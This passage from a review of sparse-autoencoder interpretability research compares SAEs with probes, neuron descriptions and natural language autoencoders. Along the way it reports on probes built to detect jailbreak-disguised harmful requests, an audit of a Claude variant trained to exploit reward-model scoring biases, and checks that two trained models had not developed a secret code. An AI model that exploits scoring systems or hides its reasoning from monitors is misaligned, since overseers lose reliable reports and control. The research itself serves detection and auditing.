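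A feature kept near its random start can still move substantially toward a concept. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction $\mathbf{r}$ is almost perpendicular to any given concept $\mathbf{d}$. A feature can therefore move to $0.8\mathbf{r}+0.6\mathbf{d}$, which gives it a similarity of 0.6 to the concept, without breaking the 0.8 limit on similarity to its start. Its encoder is also free to learn when the concept is present. Tightening the limit to 0.95 still allows a similarity of 0.31 to the concept. With that limit, probing accuracy fell to 0.64 and causal editing to 0.68.

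Even so, the differences are uncomfortably small. About 30% of the features in an SAE with a random encoder had interpretability scores above 0.7, though such an SAE shouldn't find meaningful features. Among 73,728 features, some will match a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs in general. They recommend training deliberately weakened versions alongside any new design and comparing them on each measure separately.

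### Training the same SAE again

If SAEs find the network's own features, two runs that differ only in their seed should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose tested this by training two SAEs on the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Each SAE had 32,768 features and was trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They paired the features one to one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared if both methods gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

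Only 42% of features were shared between SAEs trained with different random seeds. For SAEs with 131,072 features on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the features in one SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unshared features were hard to explain, but some were clear, such as one for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. A single training run therefore misses some interpretable features.

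In these experiments, larger dictionaries and more active features reduced the overlap, and longer training increased it. SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues got a more detailed picture by training 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. They checked how often each feature reappeared in the other 95 runs, counting any feature whose direction had a similarity of at least 0.7. The average was about 75%. They call a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%:

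| SAE type | Active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

So TopK's better reconstructions came with less reproducible features. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a more extreme version of the same trend. After a billion training tokens, about 64% of features were stable when 64 were active at a time and 56% when 128 were, but almost none were stable at 256. The paper also uses statistics from a single run to predict fairly well which features are stable, which would spare researchers repeated training runs.

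Dictionary size had no consistent effect on feature stability in Gerasimov's experiments. Going from 16,384 to 65,536 features raised the share of stable features at layer 4 of Pythia-160M from 42% to 63%. At layer 7 of the same model, the stable share fell from 51% to 32%, and the unstable share rose from 6% to 47%. At layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, the stable share fell from 68% to 51%. A stability figure from one layer or dictionary size may therefore not hold for another.

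Unstable features also seem to matter less. They fired less often than stable ones, and removing four times as many of them damaged GPT-2's predictions much less. Their explanations were more often about spelling, such as words starting with "wr". Barez and colleagues similarly summarize the field as finding that frequent features with clear meanings tend to persist and rare ones vary, and that often fewer than half persist overall.

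An SAE can cover a plane, like a curve, in several equally good ways, which may explain some of the instability. For example, one SAE might use three features at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another might use three at 60, 180 and 300. Both can describe every point in the plane, but no feature in one has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any feature in the other. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that two runs converge on the same features under four conditions, including that there is only one best dictionary. The plane breaks that condition, so more data would not help. In GPT-2, about 8% of features remained unstable after training on up to 10 billion tokens.

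Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features from different runs occupy much the same subspace. This fits the explanation, but the subspace has an effective size of roughly 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, so considerable overlap would occur by chance. They also pooled the features of SAEs from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the features that reappeared most often and trained the result briefly. The new SAE explained about as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features.

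Paulo and Belrose think the matches that Balagansky's team found between layers probably depend on a shared seed, since Google DeepMind told them that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same one. Korznikov's team found that a tenth of the way through training, their SAE had almost reached its final accuracy, but most of its directions still had a similarity of around 0.8 to their random starting values. SAEs trained on different layers could therefore end up with similar directions partly because they started from the same values.

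### Matching by direction and matching by activity

The figure of 42% is the share of features that pass a cutoff, so it can be true alongside the higher average in Wang and Ge's comparison of Pythia and Mamba, where features from two SAEs on the same Pythia model had an average best-match correlation of 0.81. For example, if 42% of features had a correlation of 0.98 and the rest had 0.69, just below a cutoff of 0.7, the average would be 0.81.

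Wang and Ge's team also used more lenient matching criteria. They let a feature match any feature at any layer and let several features share a match, while Paulo and Belrose required a unique partner at the same layer and agreement between encoder and decoder. The two studies also trained their SAEs on different activations, one using the residual stream and the other an MLP layer.

Matching by activity doesn't always find more shared features than matching by direction. When Peng's team compared dictionaries of different sizes, slightly fewer features persisted by activity. In *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026), pairs of features from different seeds whose activity had a correlation of at least 0.6 had an average directional similarity of about 0.83 when the SAEs were trained on the same kind of data, either images or text. Features that fire together therefore usually point in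 similar directions, and most of the gap between 42% and 0.81 probably comes from the counting rules. The instability of WriteSAE's learned matrices is much more serious.

### Features with known answers

Stable features could still be wrong, since two runs can produce the same error. Testing for this requires knowing the right answer. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used models trained on chess and Othello games, where researchers can check whether features correspond to facts about the board, such as a knight on F3.

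Heap and colleagues reported that SAEs recovered considerably more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from one with random weights. This may be because the latest move gives little information about the rest of the board, so features that only identify the current token are of little use. Another reason for caution in applying the result to language, according to Heap's team, is that most concepts in text are rare, whereas useful chess concepts need not be.

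Artificial activations allow a stricter test, because the researcher chooses every direction. In the experiment described earlier in connection with the atomic theory, Korznikov's team planted 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions. In the harder version, the most common direction was active on about one input in 16 and the rarest on one in 300,000. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, so this measure did not distinguish them, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered 7% to 9%.

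One reason is that common features account for most of the variance. With the frequencies in this experiment, the most common 9% of directions produce about 59% of all activity. An SAE that found only those would explain roughly 59% of the variance, and could approximate some of the rest with mixtures.

Frequency can't be the whole explanation, because BatchTopK recovered almost no directions even when all of them were equally common. The other reason is that a large dictionary can approximate almost any vector. In 100 dimensions, the best of 3,200 random directions typically has a similarity of about 0.36 to a given vector, which explains 13% of it. The next one explains about 13% of what remains. After 20 such steps, directions unrelated to the true ones would explain roughly 90% of the vector.

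Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, saw this happen with an SAE that chooses its features one at a time in just this way. It reconstructed activations better without learning the true features. Their benchmark is more realistic than Korznikov's data, with 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, some of them correlated or arranged in hierarchies. Korznikov's team tried their four types of SAE on it, with these results for 100 active features:

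| SAE type | Variance explained | Average similarity between true directions and closest features |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 94.7% | 0.83 |
| BatchTopK | 89.1% | 0.49 |
| JumpReLU | 88.9% | 0.50 |
| Matryoshka | 84.0% | 0.38 |

TopK again did best on the artificial data. But on real activations from Gemma, weakened TopK SAEs were as competitive as the others, so Korznikov and colleagues suspect that TopK's advantage is an artefact of the artificial data. TopK features were also less stable than ReLU features in GPT-2.

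How well SAEs recover true features depends heavily on how sparse those features are. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that SAEs generally fail to recover all the true features unless they are extremely sparse. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025), Chen, Sheen and colleagues recovered nearly all of 4,096 planted features with a new training method, but only three were active in each example. These results suggest that SAEs may struggle with the memory of recurrent models, which holds many features at once.

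The SAE's own sparsity setting also matters. In *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show that an SAE with the wrong setting can mix features that tend to occur together. If one planted feature often accompanies four others, the SAE adds some of its direction to theirs, and if it tends to be absent when they are present, the SAE subtracts some. The right setting depends on how many features are active at once, which nobody knows for a real network.

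Even when the true features are known, recovery can be measured in several ways. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes SynthSAEBench's two scores, one for how closely the directions match and one for whether features fire on the right inputs. Shi and colleagues note that the best number of active features depends on which kind of score is used, and warn against comparing recovery percentages from different experiments. All these tests also assume that concepts are single directions, so they can show whether an SAE can find such directions but not whether a real network has them.

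### Layers and architectures that the controls cover

| Control | Layers | Networks other than ordinary language transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Many layers of Pythia, ten of SmolLM2-135M | Chess models, which are also transformers |
| Partly frozen SAEs | Two of Gemma 2 2B, one of Llama 3 8B | None |
| Repeated training | GPT-2 across its depth, three of Gemma 2 2B | Recurrent memory in WriteSAE, physics networks |
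| Planted features | One set of activations at a time | Does not apply |

*PhysSAE* (2026) describes a seed test for the physics networks, which are small models trained to solve differential equations. The test also matches two completely random dictionaries to show how much similarity chance alone would produce. For images, Korznikov's team inspected features from trained and random SAEs by eye at four layers of CLIP, a vision transformer. Some trained features were clearer at layers 3 and 9, but many at layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. The team did not test transcoders or crosscoders.

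The comparison of Mamba and Pythia still needs a random-weight control, especially since Heap's results show that single-token features, which matched best between the two models, also appear in untrained networks.

The seed tests are the most informative about depth. The share of stable features in GPT-2 rose from 34% at layer 4 to 48% at layer 10, and stable features were much more likely than unstable ones to have a match in the next layer. Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap between seeds was nearly constant across Pythia's middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last one. The planted-feature tests don't address depth because each SAE receives activations from one place. A benchmark that split each known concept between two layers, as in the sarcasm example, would directly test whether crosscoders recover the concept. The closest existing test used a hand-built network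 with two MLP layers, where the cross-layer transcoder reconstructed everything but skipped a step.

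## Comparisons with probes, neurons and written explanations

Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so researchers have also judged SAEs by whether they help with practical tasks. An SAE that captured a model's concepts should make it easier to detect a concept, change the model's behaviour or discover something unexpected. Several groups compared SAEs with simpler methods on such tasks in 2025, and the simpler methods usually performed better.

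### Probing with scarce or flawed labels

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect one chosen property. The usual kind, logistic regression, multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. An SAE probe does the same with the strengths of a few SAE features. It might do better when labelled examples are scarce, because it has fewer weights to learn and each one applies to a concept the SAE has already learned.

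Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, mainly at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they built SAE probes from the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between positive and negative examples. They compared these probes with five standard methods applied directly to the activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks.

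The team tested how much SAE probes would help a researcher who already has the standard methods. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. Having more options makes it more likely that the chosen method did well on the validation data by luck.

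On average, SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement in any of the harder conditions the team tried. These were training sets of 2 to 1,024 examples, sets in which 5% to 95% of the examples were positive, and sets with up to half of the labels flipped at random.

SAE probes also generalized worse to test texts that differed from the training texts. In one task, detecting the phrase "living room", a single feature had an AUC of 0.99 in English. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) When the team translated the test sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature doesn't respond to the French phrase. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responded in several languages, but it was a selected example.

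Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported that SAE probes had a slight advantage on one dataset when they used each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text instead of its strength on the last token. On 60 datasets, this change raised the share of tasks that SAE probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%. But when Kantamneni's team added a baseline that could also use the whole text, by learning which tokens to weight most, the share fell to 8.7%. According to the team's post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the researchers worked harder on the baseline.

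These results are strong evidence against routinely using SAEs to build classifiers, but weaker evidence that the features are wrong, because, as the team acknowledges, even a model's true features might have only a small advantage over ordinary probes.

### Google DeepMind's test on harmful intent

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose a task closer to AI safety, detecting harmful requests even when a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards) disguises them. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts, using layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources with different jailbreaks. They expected SAE probes to handle the new prompts better, since a probe with only a few features has less capacity to learn accidental patterns.

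An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect on the new prompts, with an AUC above 0.999. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes with more SAE features fit it, but did worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

This is partly because the SAE discards relevant information. Training a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the real activation lowered its AUC by only 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt, but by 0.048 on the new ones. On the new prompts, the probe trained on reconstructions ranked about one pair in 20 wrongly, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 for the probe trained on real activations. An SAE can therefore seem adequate for a task when tested on familiar inputs but do worse on new ones.

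The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs, because the team had used them to clean the data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts fired on question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. Removing such differences before training also helped the linear probe.

The team didn't know why the SAE probes did worse. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAEs may have failed to learn the relevant concepts. Other groups had found similar results for steering and removing knowledge from models, and clear successes were rare. The team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in it. They turned to comparing models, studying models trained to deceive, and interpreting reasoning models. They still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring puzzling behaviour, and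 DeepMind later released Gemma Scope 2.

### Steering, and the quality of feature descriptions

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting and steering 500 concepts at each of four sites, two layers of Gemma 2 2B and two of Gemma 2 9B. The concepts came from published descriptions of Gemma Scope features, so each should have had a matching feature. Methods that needed training used 144 labelled examples per concept. For steering, a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero.

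| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
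| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Choosing the SAE feature with labelled examples closed about 90% of the gap in detection. This suggests that the dictionaries mostly had a suitable feature, but choosing by description picked the wrong one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automated descriptions tend to focus on individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts. The detection test may also have been too easy, since counting words did about as well as the best SAE feature.

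Better selection of SAE features didn't improve steering, and telling the model what to do worked far better than steering with any of them. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAEs, so detection and steering evidently need different directions.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offer a partial rebuttal in *Steering LLMs?*. When they selected and labelled features with their own supervised procedure, SAEs came close to LoRA's steering performance on the same benchmark. That would be a large improvement, though LoRA was well behind prompting. Supervision also removes one of the main attractions of SAEs, that they don't need labelled examples.

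### Better scores without better features

Developers of new SAE designs have mostly tried to improve reconstruction at a given sparsity. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested whether such improvements make SAEs more useful. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and of Pythia-160M and scored them on eight measures.

One measure tests for feature absorption. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for words starting with S and another for "snake". Both should fire on "snake", but the SAE can use one fewer active feature by adding the "starts with S" direction to the snake feature and turning the general one off. The general feature then fires on most S words, with exceptions that nobody would guess from its description. Another measure, based on SHIFT, sets about 20 gender-related features to zero and checks how much this improves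 a classifier that has learned to use gender when identifying professions.

Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight measures at the usual levels of sparsity, despite slightly worse reconstruction. Increasing the dictionary from about 4,000 features to 65,000 improved reconstruction and automated interpretability scores, but in most designs it also increased absorption and made it harder to remove unwanted concepts. Matryoshka SAEs largely avoided both problems. The standard measures can therefore improve with scale while the concepts become more fragmented. However, all dictionary sizes used the same amount of training data, which may have put the larger ones at a disadvantage. The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs in removing unwanted concepts also did not appear in Pythia.

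Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024. Probes based on newer designs performed slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

Smith and colleagues point out that average interpretability can also mislead, because it counts rare and common features equally. In a dictionary of 1,000 features, 990 might be perfectly clear but each fire on one token in 10,000, while the other ten are incomprehensible and each fire on half of all tokens. Then 99% of the features are interpretable, but about five features are active on a typical token, and 98% of that activity comes from the incomprehensible ones. The team recommends also reporting scores weighted by how often each feature fires.

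### Looking for unknown concepts

Defenders of SAEs reply that these comparisons test the wrong use. A researcher must know what to look for before training a probe, but an SAE can reveal something that nobody thought to label. The 2025 position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* takes this view.

Finding flaws in datasets is the best-documented example. Besides DeepMind's question-mark example, Kantamneni's team found a feature that distinguished human from ChatGPT text with an AUC of 0.82, although it fired mainly on punctuation. The ChatGPT texts in that dataset were more likely to end with a full stop. In a well-known dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, another feature repeatedly fired on ungrammatical sentences that were labelled grammatical. A majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the dataset's labels.

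Logistic regression could have revealed both problems. For the ChatGPT dataset, the team ran the ordinary classifier over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it responded most to punctuation. But they did this after the SAE had shown them what was wrong, so they already knew what to look for. Smith and colleagues were unsure that they would have noticed the question marks with linear probes alone. An SAE also separates several clues into different features, whereas a probe combines them in one direction. The evidence supports using SAEs as a convenient way to explore, but it doesn't show that they find things other methods can't.

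### Applications in Qwen models

*Qwen-Scope* used its SAEs in model development. In the experiment most relevant to the discovery argument, the team used them to look for gaps in safety training data. They listed safety-related features of Qwen3-8B, found those that no example in a sample of the existing data activated, and had a language model write new examples for them. They kept only the examples that activated the intended feature.

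Fine-tuning on 4,000 real examples and 4,000 synthetic examples aimed at particular features gave a safety accuracy of 77.75%, compared with 72% when the synthetic examples were about safety but not aimed at particular features. Fine-tuning on 120,000 real examples gave 78.75%. This is a useful result with a well-matched baseline, but all of the improvement came from refusing fewer harmless prompts, with refusals falling from 36% to 20.5%. The success rate of harmful prompts rose from 20% to 24%.

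The toxicity classifier is simpler. It uses a few features that fire more often on toxic texts than on clean ones, and labels a text toxic if any of them fires on any token. In English, its F1 score was above 0.90 at the best layer of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. Features selected in English also worked well in Russian and French, but less well in Arabic, Chinese and Amharic. Selecting features with a tenth of the data kept about 99% of the performance. The classifier is easy to inspect, but the paper doesn't compare it with an ordinary trained probe, the kind of baseline that outperformed SAEs in the studies above.

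The work on unwanted language switching has better baselines. Multilingual models occasionally slip into another language in the middle of an answer. The team found features for particular languages whose input rises in the tokens before a switch, and added a term to the fine-tuning loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \lambda\sum_{s}\text{ReLU}(a_s-\alpha_s)$$

Here $a_s$ is the input to an unwanted language's feature before the SAE sets inactive features to zero, and $\alpha_s$ is its normal average on text in the correct language. The model therefore pays a penalty only when the input is unusually high. These are the percentages of answers that switched language after training on the larger of two datasets:

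| Training method | 1.7B, into Chinese | 1.7B, into Korean | 8B, into Chinese | 8B, into Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.43 |
| With reinforcement learning | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| With a penalty that does not use the SAE | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| With the SAE term | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.07 |

The SAE term did best in almost every test, though sometimes by a small margin, and reinforcement learning did slightly better in one test with Russian. After training on the smaller dataset, the 8B model's scores on seven general benchmarks changed by between −2.9 and +2.4 points. None of the baselines suppresses a direction found without an SAE, such as the difference between average activations in two languages. The results therefore show that acting on internal activity can help, but not that an SAE is the best way to choose the direction.

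Another experiment used features for repetition to stop models from getting stuck in loops. During reinforcement learning, the team strengthened these features for one practice answer in each group, so that the model regularly produced a repetitive answer and learned to avoid it. Repetition fell faster and further than with ordinary reinforcement learning in three models, including the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B. This is some evidence that features can serve the same function beyond standard transformers, although producing repetitive answers in a simpler way might have worked too.

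### Neurons without a dictionary

All these comparisons rest on the assumption that a network's own neurons are poor units to study. Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire challenged this assumption in a November 2026 companion to Cammarata's essay on InceptionV1. They studied the neurons in the MLP experts of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each neuron's value is the product of two numbers computed from the input, so it can be strongly positive or negative.

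In a first test of sparsity, removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time the model ran raised its loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence comes from its extreme values, roughly the top and bottom 3%.

To see what a neuron does, researchers traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouped similar cases into modes. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, also has a rare mode for tornadoes. Grouping by function could make neurons look simpler than grouping by the texts on which they fire, because unrelated texts may require the same computation.

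AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, which the team tested in three ways:

- A language model used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text.
- Replacing the neuron's strong activations with values predicted from the description recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from removing it.
- Text written from the description could make the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

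Distinguishing passages that strongly activate a neuron from random text is an easy test. Suppose a neuron fires strongly on one passage in 1,000, and the judge classifies 95% of both the strongly activating passages and the others correctly. In 1,000 ordinary passages, the judge would wrongly flag about 50 for each real case. The other two tests are harder because the description must predict how strongly the neuron fires or work on new text.

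The paper also includes baselines that use random directions instead of neurons. Like the random-network controls for SAEs, they matter because almost any direction might get a plausible description.

The results weaken the premise that researchers must decompose neurons before they can interpret a language model. Unlike a dictionary, neurons need no extra training, don't change with an SAE's seed and leave no reconstruction error. But a description in terms of neurons may be much longer. If a layer computed 5,000 neurons for a token, keeping 7.8% of them would leave 390, compared with the 50 or 100 active features in a typical SAE. Some concepts may also exist only as combinations of neurons, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic. Their method also doesn't apply directly to the residual stream, which has no neurons.

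### Turning activations into text

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) replace the dictionary with ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained them at Anthropic on several Claude models. An NLA consists of two language models that start as copies of the model being studied. The verbalizer $V$ receives an activation in place of a token and writes a description. The reconstructor $R$, which has only the layers up to the one being studied, turns the description back into an activation. Training minimises

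$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x}-R(\mathbf{t})\|_2^2, \qquad \mathbf{t}\sim V(\mathbf{x})$$

where $\mathbf{t}$ is the text. The reconstructor learns from its errors directly, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for text that allows a better reconstruction.

This loss doesn't require the text to be readable or true, so the team first trained the verbalizer to imitate Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. At this stage, NLAs typically explained 30% to 40% of the variance, and after full training they explained 60% to 80%. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced the variance explained only slightly, so the two models don't seem to have developed a secret code.

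The text's main advantage over a fixed dictionary is its ability to express new combinations of ideas. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, its NLA descriptions suggested that the model had inferred the user was really a Russian speaker. These descriptions led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

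The team also compared NLAs with SAEs in an audit. AI agents had to find the root cause of odd behaviour in a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that, like the model that recommended chocolate for soup, exploits scoring biases. With an NLA, agents could succeed without seeing the training data. SAEs did not reliably help in any setting. They revealed features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the general idea of exploiting a scoring system.

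This is direct evidence against SAEs on the kind of task their defenders recommend them for. But the NLA had an advantage, because it started as a copy of the altered model, which had been trained on documents about the biases, while the SAE was trained only on generic text. The result also depended on the layer. An NLA two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific biases but not the scoring systems.

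The most serious drawback of NLAs is that their descriptions often include false details about the text, such as naming a Korean historical source that the passage never mentions. Broad themes and claims that recur over several tokens are more reliable. Researchers can check claims about the text, but not claims about the model's internal reasoning. The description of an SAE feature can also be misleading, but the feature's strength is a simple function of the activation.

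Editing a description can also change the model's behaviour. For a rhyme that Opus 4.6 would normally end with "rabbit", the team changed the description's theme from rabbits to mice, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then produced the intended rhyme only about half the time.

NLAs take far more compute to use than SAEs. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a 1,000-token text means generating half a million tokens. An SAE needs only a few matrix operations per activation, so it can run on far more text. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement stage of NLA training alone took 1.5 days on 16 H100 chips, or about 576 chip-hours.

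A dictionary also has fixed units that researchers can count, match between layers and connect in attribution graphs. An NLA describes one activation at a time and doesn't show how the network computed it. *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers* (Hao) proposes a variant that would describe what happens between two layers, but this work is at an early stage.

Unlike SAEs, the NLA design also requires a studied model that can generate natural language. A copy of a protein model or an image classifier can't describe activations in English, so NLAs for those networks would need a separate language model trained to describe their activations.
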